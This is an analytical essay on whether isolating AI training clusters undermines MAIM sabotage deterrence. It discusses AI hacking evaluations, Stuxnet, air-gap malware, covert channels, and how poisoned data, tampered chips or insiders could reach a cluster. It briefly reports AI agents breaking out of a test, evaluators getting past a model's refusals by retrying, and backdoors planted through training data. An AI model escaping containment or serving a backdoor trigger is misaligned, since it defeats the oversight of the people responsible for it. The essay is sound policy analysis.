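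Hardening for innocent reasons has become more common since Hendrycks and Khoja wrote. OpenAI responded to the hacking ability of its GPT-6 Astra model with stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Encrypted checkpoints hinder thieves, and isolation can hinder both thieves and saboteurs, but OpenAI said it adopted these measures because the model itself was dangerous. A foreign analyst would be wrong to treat them as proof of a bid for dominance.

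Refusing transparency is probably stronger evidence of belligerence than hardening alone, but a state might also turn inspectors away because it fears they would help its rival steal the model. A developer that discovers sabotage will want to fix the weakness that allowed it, whatever its government's intentions. Attacks meant to test whether the state is belligerent would therefore cause some of the hardening that its rivals then count as proof.

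### Theft as a form of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list the theft of model weights among acts of sabotage, even though the original model keeps running. A state that seeks dominance needs a capability that nobody else has, so a rival that steals a copy narrows that state's lead. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention theft alongside disruption, warning that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of both.

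This makes it harder to separate protection against theft from immunity to sabotage. By the logic of the ladder, even a compromise cluster that blocks large outgoing transfers but still lets a saboteur send commands in takes an option away from rival states. They could spoil a training run but could no longer catch up by copying the result, so they would have to rely more on methods that do damage.

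How much a state would lose depends on its resources and on what it fears. China has large data centers and its own AI companies, and could quickly put a stolen model to use, while Russia has fewer chips to run one on. During a recursion, a stolen model would soon be out of date unless the thief could keep stealing or had enough computing power to continue the research itself.

Stealing model weights does not help a rival that mainly fears loss of control, because it creates a second copy of a dangerous system, perhaps in a less secure building from which terrorists could take it. Theft by states therefore conflicts with the goal of keeping weights from spreading, and a supporter of MAIM could reasonably stop defending theft and defend only the other kinds of sabotage. That would make anti-theft measures easier to accept, though they would still affect a state that feared being left behind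 by a well-controlled AI.

### The middle level of security

Barnett and Scher give a testable condition for the security that MAIM needs. AI projects must be secure enough to keep their models from non-state groups but still let countries see and sabotage one another's progress. They do not advocate this arrangement, which they think carries a high risk of war, and would prefer an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development.

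One part of the condition is that a rival must notice a bid for dominance and disrupt it before it succeeds. The time to detect the bid plus the time to sabotage it must therefore be shorter than the breakout time, which is how long the leading state needs to get secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. A rival that needs three months to notice and two to act will be in time if breakout takes a year, but too late if it takes six weeks. Hardening a cluster slows both detection and sabotage.

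Barnett and Scher add that some dangerous abilities may require only a little extra training of an existing model, which outsiders would struggle to detect. They also question whether sabotage can work repeatedly, because each attack a developer discovers helps it improve its defenses, and usable methods might eventually run out.

For the rest of the condition to hold, the least capable state that MAIM relies on to make threats must be better at breaking in than the most capable terrorists or criminals, and developers must set their security between those two levels. Some attacks on RAND's 2024 list were probably feasible only for states, which implies that such a gap existed.

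### Whether AI is closing the gap

Skilled hackers used to account for much of a state's advantage over a criminal gang, and AI is making some of their skills easier to acquire. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that AI models can complete. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of task the best models could complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That would be almost a sixfold increase each year. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded this estimate. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

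AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview also solved a second network that no model had solved before. But these networks are small and undefended, and the models start with access to them. AISI says its results don't show how well models would do against real, defended systems, and a frontier training cluster ought to be one of the best defended.

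On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company says that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find unreported flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction. RAND had recommended isolation largely because capable states keep a supply of such flaws, and if OpenAI's assessment is right, a model can now find them too.

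OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed, with stronger protections against harmful hacking. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber capabilities. Stealing the weights would let a criminal use everything Astra can do, which an ordinary account doesn't allow as long as these restrictions hold. A theft from one developer might then give small groups the means to break into many others.

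Those who can't steal a frontier model can wait for a similar open-weight model, which anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well on AISI's shorter hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the 32-step network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

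Open-weight models are also cheap to use, and their developers can't withdraw them. AISI estimated that a full run on one of its networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model was less capable. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by retrying a few times.

If the same lag applied to Astra, anyone could download a model with equal hacking skills between January and April 2027. It may well take longer. AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat the leaps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a newer model's results suggest that this is difficult. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on July 16, performed significantly below the latest frontier models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI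 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But in 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison is with versions a government or thief might have rather than those the public can use.

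A separate test, CyScenarioBench, found a smaller gap. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on this set of long attacks at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of the attacks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 now has too. The strongest closed models are still clearly better at continuing a long operation after setbacks.

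On this evidence, smaller groups probably can't yet hack as well as a leading state. But developers who want to keep them out in 2027 or 2028 have to start fixing the flaws that AI can find, and foreign intelligence agencies would use the same flaws to spy on a project or sabotage it. If defenders fix these flaws before attackers find them, perhaps with the help of models like Astra, rival states lose much of their access over the network; otherwise, criminals and terrorists can get in too. Against network attacks, the middle level of security, which keeps out smaller groups but not states, therefore lasts only while states have better AI than everyone else or more skill in using it.

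That advantage is also uneven. American agencies could plausibly get access to the best closed models. The leading open models in these tests are Chinese, so China's agencies may have little better for attacking American clusters than models anyone can download, unless they have stronger secret ones.

### What states still do better

The best reply on behalf of MAIM is that states never relied on hacking skill alone. They can recruit insiders, tamper with equipment before it reaches the customer, and get close to buildings and cables. A terrorist group that downloads a model still lacks embassies from which to run agents, influence over a chip manufacturer, and the staff and money that a leading state can put into a top-priority operation.

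Strong incentives to protect a project may not be enough against a state that wants its secrets. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the F-35 fighter as an example. The US spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone, yet China stole many of the plans and used them to build a similar fighter. The speaker attributes the theft partly to the project's complexity. Training clusters are also complex, and each company that supplies chips, cooling equipment or software gives a state another place to start an attack.

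An air gap could help restore the middle level of security. AISI's simulated attacks start with the attacker already inside, but getting inside an air-gapped cluster is most of the difficulty. A small group that depends on remote hacking could not get in, while a state could still use its agents and its access to suppliers. AI is narrowing states' advantage over other attackers in remote hacking, so developers would preserve that advantage by closing off remote access.

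The methods left to states would be slower, though, which matters when a rival has to act within the breakout time. A chip embargo is hardly covert, and it would delay the next cluster more than the one already running. Recruiting the right engineer can take years, and an agency has to tamper with hardware before the developer installs it. Barnett and Scher ask whether countries could instead agree to set up ways to disable one another's data centers. Without such an agreement, states would have to plant agents and altered equipment in one another's AI projects long before anybody tried to gain dominance, and a government that discovered them might conclude that an attack had already begun.

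## The case for denying rivals any sabotage option

Isolating a cluster takes options away from saboteurs, but this matters only if those options would have worked. Several critics of MAIM doubt that they would. If a determined state would build superintelligence despite the threat of sabotage, there is little deterrence for an air gap to undermine. A bolder view is that the leading state should deliberately shut saboteurs out to preserve its chance at the decisive lead that MAIM would have it give up. David Abecassis holds the first view but not the second. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that sabotage is too weak to hold back a determined rival, but he wants deterrence to start earlier rather than a race.

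### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence reliable. By their count, MAIM fails four and may fail the other three. One of those three is confidence that an attack would succeed. A state that launches nuclear missiles can count on enough of them arriving to do terrible damage, but a state that hacks a training cluster can't be sure the attack will work. Even if it ruins one training run, the developer may be able to move the work to another site.

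Developers can also recover from interference with a training run. They track a model's performance closely during training, so Abecassis expects them to notice interference long before the run ends. They can then go back to the last good checkpoint and lose only the work done since. Attackers using malware to destroy hardware would have trouble reaching enough of it. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have. AI chips come in different makes and sit in buildings run by different companies, and an operator that notices an attack can turn off the power.

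Abecassis has also seen sabotage tried in tabletop exercises, where people act out a crisis between governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese sides often slowed each other's projects through sabotage, but he had not seen a game in which hacking, spying or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits the sample is small. The results also depend on how well the organizers assume sabotage works, so they are weak evidence about real clusters.

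Going back to a checkpoint doesn't help if nobody knows which checkpoints are good. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, December 2025) points out that China could plant a backdoor in an American model, or just claim that it had. The model might be finished on time, but American commanders would hesitate to use it for anything sensitive. An air gap would make such a claim harder to believe, though not absurd, since data and hardware still have to come from outside.

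Hendrycks and Khoja want to gain some years for negotiation, so sabotage only has to delay a project, not stop it for good. A delay can also matter a lot between countries that are only months apart in AI development. Delaney estimated a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the US would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

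That deterrent is weak but not worthless, and Delaney's estimate covers everything from hacking to nuclear detonations high above the US. A reader who commented on the review thought China was about 95 percent likely to use the milder methods but only about 20 percent likely to use direct strikes. All these numbers are personal guesses. But if the reader is roughly right, an air gap blocks many of the methods a rival is most likely to use, so the claim that little is lost looks too strong.

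### Red lines and counter-threats

Everyone can recognize a nuclear launch, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney ask which step should prompt China to act, and worry that the US could keep advancing without ever clearly justifying an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as the red line. Abecassis doubts that this line is clear enough, because AI will speed up AI research gradually.

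Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

Wildeford and Delaney draw a different lesson from the same policy. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear war by using one to disable an American AI project. Both lessons can be right, since a vague threat may well deter, but in this case it deters the saboteur. If the threat protects the grid in general, it probably also protects the power plants that supply training clusters, and those plants are among the targets on MAIM's escalation ladder.

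The best reply in defense of MAIM is that a state can't easily retaliate against an attacker it can't identify. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, which is persuasive for covert sabotage of a connected cluster but less so for an isolated one. To sabotage an isolated cluster, the attacker needs an insider or altered equipment, and investigators who catch the insider may learn who sent them. Attacking the power supply avoids the air gap, but it is hard to hide and there would be few suspects.

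Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a country could use AI to hit back after an attack, as nuclear deterrence requires. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by preemption, so a state doesn't have to hit back. This answers the objection whether or not the cluster is isolated. But preemption works only if a state can reach the target in time, and isolation makes that harder.

### Racing in spite of the threat

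Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raise an objection that applies even if sabotage usually works. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state would lose about as much by halting its AI program as it would if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this reasoning can be. Suppose finishing a project would cost $100 billion and success would be worth $1 trillion to the state. If rivals have an 80 percent chance of wrecking the project, the state still has a 20 percent chance of gaining $1 trillion, which is worth $200 billion on average, or twice the cost. The expected value falls below the cost only when the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 90 percent, and a government that believes it is competing for world dominance will value success at much more than $1 trillion.

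Governments don't always choose the option with the highest expected value. Abecassis thinks cautious leaders might give up a project that was very likely to fail, even if the possible gains were enormous, but he doesn't think sabotage can make failure that likely. To deter them, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and he considers this much more likely to get out of control.

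Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack could prevent the attack, so the threat of sabotage may give states a reason to hurry. He and his colleagues also fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and start a war over a misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger of misjudged attacks, but they blame it on the race to superintelligence and think clear escalation ladders would make such attacks less likely.

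Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage rivals that use especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A threatened state can back down without giving up its AI program. It can develop AI more slowly, with humans doing or supervising the research, and keep most of the benefits, so backing down harms it much less than being sabotaged would. This works only if rivals can tell which kind of research is going on. If they can't see into an isolated cluster, they may attack a cautious project as readily as a reckless one, and the state gains little by being cautious.

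Abecassis objects that MAIM's plan for getting better information is circular, because a state threatens sabotage to make its rival accept inspections but needs the inspections to know when a threat is justified. He suggests drawing the red line around things outsiders can observe instead, by restricting the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Deterrence would then prevent countries from developing advanced AI in the first place, but this would also delay its benefits.

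An air gap would matter much less under such a scheme. A rival can see that somebody is building a very large data center without reading its network traffic, and could object before the chips were installed. But governments would have to act on weaker evidence of danger, against facilities that also do a lot of ordinary work.

### Hardening as a national strategy

Wildeford and Delaney also sketch what the US could do if it refused to accept MAIM. It would harden its AI projects, hide their progress, and commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. A rival would be unsure where to strike, doubtful that the strike would work, and afraid of the response.

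Denying rivals any way to sabotage its AI projects would let the US keep the option of a decisive victory. Wildeford and Delaney write that under MAIM, countries would lock in the current balance of power, and the US would lose a chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. They call denying sabotage risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm coordination on red lines and escalation. They don't claim to know which approach would serve the US better, and they warn that an AI arms race could end in a world war, a loss of control over AI, or both.

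*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher, compares similar options. It rates the risk of war as high both in a US government race for control over global AI and in a world where countries threaten to sabotage one another. It rates the risks of losing control of AI and of locking in a bad regime as high for the race and medium for the sabotage scenario. These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who want to halt frontier development altogether. But if they are right, a government that rejects MAIM for fear of war doesn't reduce that risk by racing, and it loses the slower pace that sabotage would have imposed.

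*Superintelligence Strategy* treats hardening as part of the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone.

Secrecy also makes it hard to reassure rivals. Delaney lists, without endorsing them, policies for people who would rather see the US race than accept MAIM. They include hardening, threats of retaliation, and credible commitments that the US won't use its lead to crush China. For example, the rules for American AI models could say that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a model without this safeguard. He thinks the US may be reluctant to limit itself in this way. Even if it did, China would have to trust the US unless somebody could inspect the models, and a government that is hiding its progress is unlikely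 to allow that.

A state can harden its projects without seeking dominance. Under what Mazarr calls "Resilient Equilibrium," the US and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, and would hide, disperse and defend their own so that an attack wouldn't be worthwhile. The proposal depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually, and in some fields long before others, so that no country gets a sudden and complete advantage. If he is right, rivals have little reason to attack an isolated cluster. But if an intelligence recursion can turn a lead of a few months into dominance, promises and resilience may only protect the country that is ahead.

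Under Mazarr's plan, the US would try to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own infrastructure. China could reasonably do the same, and the better each side hid its infrastructure, the less the other would know. Hardening against attack can also conflict with protection against theft. Dispersing a project across several sites makes it harder to destroy, but it gives thieves more targets if each site holds a copy of the weights.

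Mueller, one of Mazarr's co-authors on the earlier critique, has since proposed a related approach with Frelinger. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), they recommend making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster during the AI race, rather than to win or slow it. They value shutting out saboteurs because it deters an attack and keeps American research going.

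Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to all such plans is that hardening takes resources away from research even if no sabotage occurs. Delaney adds that hardening might take long enough for China to catch up.

This argument is good when the cluster has not yet been isolated. Once it has, the developer has already paid for the construction, and the threat of sabotage can't make it pay again. Isolation continues to slow the developer's work, but it would accept much of that slowdown anyway to prevent theft and contain its own models. The threat adds costs only for defenses that have no other purpose, such as bunkers or duplicate power supplies. The argument still holds for those defenses, and a state that wanted full protection would still have a lot to buy, because an air gap doesn't protect a substation.

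### How sabotage uses up its own methods

Even if cyber sabotage works at first, the attacker may eventually run out of ways in, because each attack the developer notices can lead it to fix the flaw the attacker used and search for similar ones.

Suppose an intelligence agency has ten ways into a cluster and finds two more each year. If the developer closes two after every attack, an agency that attacks four times a year will run out in less than two years. After that it can attack only about once a year. This assumes the developer only repairs what it finds. If the attacks lead it to disconnect the cluster instead, it closes all the remote routes at once.

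There is some reason to expect that a company would isolate its models if it discovered a rival state corrupting them. OpenAI cut back its connections after its own agents broke out of a test, without any known foreign attack on its training. Sabotage by a rival state would be at least as strong a reason, and the company's government would probably insist on isolation.

The reader who commented on Delaney's review expected something like this. In that forecast, China and the US sabotage each other at a low level for a few years while both keep making progress. The arrangement might then collapse if hardening became too effective. AI systems could check all of a project's code and replace the human workers whom spies might have recruited, and China, unwilling to escalate, would put its effort into its own AI instead. The arrangement might also collapse if training became cheap enough to hide.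 If the computing needed for a given model falls by two-thirds each year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years.

An attacker can make its supply of exploitable flaws last longer. If the developer mistakes sabotage for an ordinary fault, it may repair the damage without finding how the attacker got in. New software also introduces new flaws, so the supply need not run out while the cluster stays connected. Threatening sabotage without carrying it out does not use up any flaws.

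A rival may not believe a threat of sabotage that has never been carried out. A state can test a nuclear missile in public and still have the others, but if it shows a rival how it would get into a cluster, the rival can close that route. If the state uses early attacks as warnings, as Hendrycks and Khoja want, it may lose a method with each warning. It could warn the rival through diplomats instead and save its methods for an emergency, but then the rival would have only its word that they work.

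This argument weakens their point about delay less than it weakens the idea of a lasting standoff. If a state needs only a few years to negotiate, a limited number of well-timed attacks may be enough. But it may get very few chances to attack a cluster that is already isolated. It couldn't quickly replace a planted engineer, and a developer that caught one would recheck everyone else. The state would be tempted to keep its agent idle until the project was close to success, when there might be no time to try anything else if the agent failed.

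## What air gaps have and have not stopped

Advocates of SL5 want isolated clusters because they expect an air gap to defeat most cyber operations, and supporters of MAIM oppose isolated clusters for the same reason. For about two decades, states have attacked air-gapped systems on military networks, in government offices and at a nuclear plant. Their malware has crossed air gaps many times, nearly always to collect information. Experts still dispute the results of the best-known attempt at sabotage across an air gap.

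### Stuxnet

Stuxnet attacked Natanz, the Iranian plant where thousands of centrifuges enrich uranium. The program took over control equipment and made centrifuges run in ways likely to break them, while hiding its activity from the operators. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* summarizes a New York Times article that reported Israel and the US had built Stuxnet together.

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, 2010) think Stuxnet must have arrived on a removable drive. Plant staff could have carried it in without knowing that their own computers were infected, and Stuxnet could have taken months to get from those computers to the control systems.

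Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, found that an early version of Stuxnet depended on people even more because, unlike a later version, it couldn't spread by itself. He infers that the attackers may have lost their ability to directly infect authorized staff's computers, or that outside contractors they couldn't reach had set up the equipment. The later version was also much easier to notice, and a little-known Belarusian antivirus company found it in 2010. Even a campaign reportedly backed by two governments may therefore have lost its human route into the plant partway through, and the method that replaced it was harder to keep secret.

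Albright and colleagues inferred the usual estimate of the damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, from quarterly reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly visited Natanz. Between November 2009 and late January 2010, Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant. It replaced about 1,000 machines, a little over a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. Up to 10 percent of centrifuges of this type broke each year, so Iran might have lost some 870 in a year without sabotage. Losing 1,000 within a few months was unusual, but bad manufacturing could also have caused it. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but left the question open, partly because they couldn't confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet looked for. Iran's president admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges,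 while the head of its atomic energy organization said Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm.

Experts disagree even more about the delay. Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back two years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of its impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and judges the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. Iran's production of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were failing, though it later needed proportionally more uranium feed for the same output. Its stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. In February 2011 the newspaper Dawn quoted a report as finding that Stuxnet had helped slow the plant's expansion but hadn't delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

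Part of this dispute is about what to measure. The stockpile shows no setback, but Iran might have enriched far more with an undamaged plant, and nobody can observe how much more. Barzashka acknowledges that growth could have been faster, in remarks quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* Langner adds that the attackers deliberately held back. He thinks they wanted to wear the centrifuges out gradually and leave Iran's engineers baffled by their own control systems. He estimates that even destroying every running centrifuge at once would have set Iran back by at most two years, because it had about 5,000 spares for the 4,000 or so in operation.

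Barzashka suspects that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran on balance. According to Infosecurity Magazine, she argues that the attack made Iran protect its nuclear sites more carefully, so later cyberattacks on them became harder. She also argues that Iran could progress quietly because the rest of the world believed its program had suffered a major setback.

Saboteurs of an AI project would probably know less about the effects of their attack than the public knows about those of Stuxnet. The public debate over Natanz relies on figures from inspectors' quarterly reports, which the attackers could also read. Nobody publishes similar reports on failed training runs, so a state that sabotaged an isolated cluster might not learn for months whether it had succeeded, unless it had a spy inside.

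### Malware built to cross air gaps

Stuxnet is unusual because it was meant to damage equipment. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) counted 17 known malware families over 15 years that could carry information across an air gap. All of them crossed on USB drives and were used for espionage, though at least one could also carry out sabotage.

Most of these families let the attacker work remotely, first infecting an internet-connected computer and then relying on an employee to carry a drive between it and the isolated network. In rarer cases, no connected computer was involved, and the evidence suggested that an accomplice on site brought the drive in and took the stolen data out.

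About half of the families could only send information out. Once inside, such a program can only do what its makers wrote into it beforehand. The other families could receive commands, though most accepted only a few simple ones, and every command had to wait for somebody to carry a drive across. A spy can usually tolerate that delay, but it is much worse for a saboteur who has to stop a particular training run before it finishes.

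The survey doesn't show how often air gaps work, since an attack that fails at the gap usually leaves researchers nothing to study. Successful attacks are also hard to find. As ESET points out, security companies discover new malware through reports from computers that run their products, and isolated computers don't send any. Several of the 17 families had been active for years before anyone exposed them, so the true number is probably higher. The rarity of sabotage doesn't prove that it is difficult, because a spy who breaks something may lose a good source of information.

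Later cases also mostly involve spying with removable drives. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes how a group called GoldenJackal stole data from isolated government computers. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Zscaler discovered that a North Korean group had acquired new tools for reaching air-gapped networks. According to *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026), the group used them for surveillance.

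Carelessness can be enough to let malware in. A virus from China spent a year inside a closed Japanese military network after arriving on an ordinary USB drive (Antipov, 2026, *Вирус из Китая проник в закрытую систему японской армии через обычный USB-накопитель*). Staff had broken the military's security rules. A frontier developer could ban USB drives, but it would still need a way to bring in data and software, and staff facing deadlines would still be tempted to take shortcuts.

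All 17 families in ESET's survey attacked Windows, whereas training clusters mostly run Linux. This is little reassurance, because a Chinese espionage group spent about a decade inside a Linux network with no internet access. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* summarizes the findings, which the security company Sygnia published in June 2026. The group broke into a public web server and moved through a chain of internal servers until it could run programs in the isolated part of the network. The servers formed a live connection, so the network was not air-gapped by Shirey's definition, although its owner may have thought it was.

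The lack of internet access also made it harder to remove the intruders. Administrators couldn't download clean copies of the altered software, and a mistake could have locked them out of their own machines. Investigators built a replica of the whole system and rehearsed each repair on it first. A developer that found spies in an isolated cluster might have to pause training for similar work, so an operation meant only to collect information could delay the project.

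### Signals that leak across the gap

An isolated computer can also leak data without anyone carrying it out. Malware can encode the data by varying something about the machine that a nearby device can detect. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University and his team have demonstrated many such methods. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a recent example, in which researchers leaked data by changing how a computer charged a phone plugged into it.

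ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that had used one of these covert channels. The attacker first has to infect the isolated computer, then place a receiver close enough to pick up the signal. Data rates are also generally low. At a hypothetical thousand bits per second, copying two terabytes of model weights would take about 500 years. A covert channel could still leak an encryption key or a short description of a training method, and a saboteur could use one to learn whether an attack had worked. The shielding in the draft SL5 standard is therefore useful for protecting secrets, but it adds little protection against sabotage.

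### What stays exposed at an isolated AI cluster

A training cluster has to take in much more from outside than the controllers at Natanz did, and each kind of delivery gives an attacker a possible way in.

Imported training data mainly helps saboteurs. An attacker can put poisoned material on the web and wait for the developer to carry it across the gap, and current screening may miss it. *Security Architecture Overview*, part of the draft SL5 standard, warns that attackers could combine poisoned data with tampered software to do more damage. But an attacker can't be sure that the developer will collect the material, keep it after filtering, or use it in the training run that matters. Once the developer has imported all the data for a run, further poisoning of the web can't affect it. Thieves gain much less from imported data, because it can't carry weights out. At most, poisoned data might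 plant a backdoor that makes the finished model reveal secrets to someone who knows the trigger.

Imported software can help both thieves and saboteurs, though it helps saboteurs more. Nevo notes that a leading AI company's code can run to billions of lines, and some of it comes from outside. Inside weight enclaves, the draft standard allows only code that the developer has tested and signed. An intruder therefore can't run a new program at will, but if a malicious change passes the tests, the developer will sign it and let it in. A change meant to spoil a computation only has to run, while a thief's code also has to get data out. The draft warns that current chips can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data, but the leak would still be subject to the enclave's limit on outbound data.

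Chips and firmware, the software built into a device, carry similar risks if a state tampers with them before delivery. Langner says that before Stuxnet, saboteurs supplied Iran's nuclear program with manipulated mechanical and electrical parts. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged Turkish-made power equipment at a pilot plant in Natanz, with limited damage. An altered chip might expose encryption keys or unprotected weights to a thief, who would again need a way to get them out. A saboteur only needs the chip to fail or miscalculate. The draft standard calls for physical inspection, tests for tampering and, where feasible, a choice of suppliers. Nevo also wants the US government to map shipping routes to find where someone could interfere with deliveries.

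Insiders are equally useful to thieves and saboteurs. Someone who works in the building may be able to carry a disk out as well as in, and two terabytes fit on a drive smaller than a phone. To guard against disloyal staff, the draft standard sets five levels of vetting and monitoring and calls for at least two people to be present in the most sensitive areas. An insider can also wait for a particular training run and adapt if the developer changes plans. Malware on an isolated network can do this only within limits its makers set in advance. A state that relies on MAIM may therefore find a well-placed engineer more useful than any program it could smuggle in.

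Attacks on power and cooling can bypass the air gap, but they help only saboteurs. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* reports that a blackout at Natanz in April 2021 was probably sabotage. Albright told Zetter that a plant can usually restore power and resume work quickly, but that a sudden blackout that also takes out the backup supply can destroy centrifuges, which have to slow down gradually. Chips have no rotors that could shatter, so a cluster could normally restart from its last checkpoint after a blackout. The developer might lose only hours or days unless the attackers destroyed equipment that was slow to replace.

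It can also be hard to tell how much an attack on a power system has achieved. US and Israeli cyber operations reportedly included deep intrusions into Iranian energy systems after the two countries went to war with Iran in February 2026. The consulting firm Ankura (2026) notes that experts have warned the reported effects may be exaggerated.

### Sabotage on demand

An air gap therefore protects better against theft than against sabotage, because a saboteur may need only a way into the cluster, without the way out that a thief needs. It still makes sabotage slower, more expensive and less likely to succeed.

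Experts disagree about how much harder an air gap makes sabotage. Langner thought that people who recommended air gaps in response to Stuxnet had misunderstood how the attack worked. He also expected others to copy its methods without a state's resources. Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), argues that such weapons are so complex to build that attack is harder, and defense more feasible, than people generally assume. Each is right about a different part of the operation. Stuxnet crossed the gap, as many other programs have, but getting a predictable result on the other side was more difficult and may have required extraordinary preparation. According to a New York Times article summarized by Schneier, Israel tested Stuxnet on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's.

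A single covert operation can succeed despite these difficulties. Stuxnet's creators could wait months for someone to carry a drive into the plant, then change the program and try again. They could settle for breaking some centrifuges. If the operation had failed completely, Iran might never have known about it, and the attackers could have tried another method.

A state that relies on sabotage for deterrence has much less freedom. Its rival decides when the crisis begins, by starting an intelligence recursion or some other forbidden project. The state must then disable a particular cluster within the breakout time and delay the project long enough to matter.

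An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an intelligence agency has a 20 percent chance each year of getting a working implant or agent into an isolated cluster. Over five years, it has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once, which might well justify a covert campaign. If it waits for the crisis and then has two months, its chance is less than 4 percent, so it has to get in years ahead and stay there. Suppose it tries for five years, and any access it gains has a 70 percent chance of still working when the crisis comes and, if it works, a 70 percent chance of causing a long enough delay. The whole operation then has only about a 33 percent chance of success.

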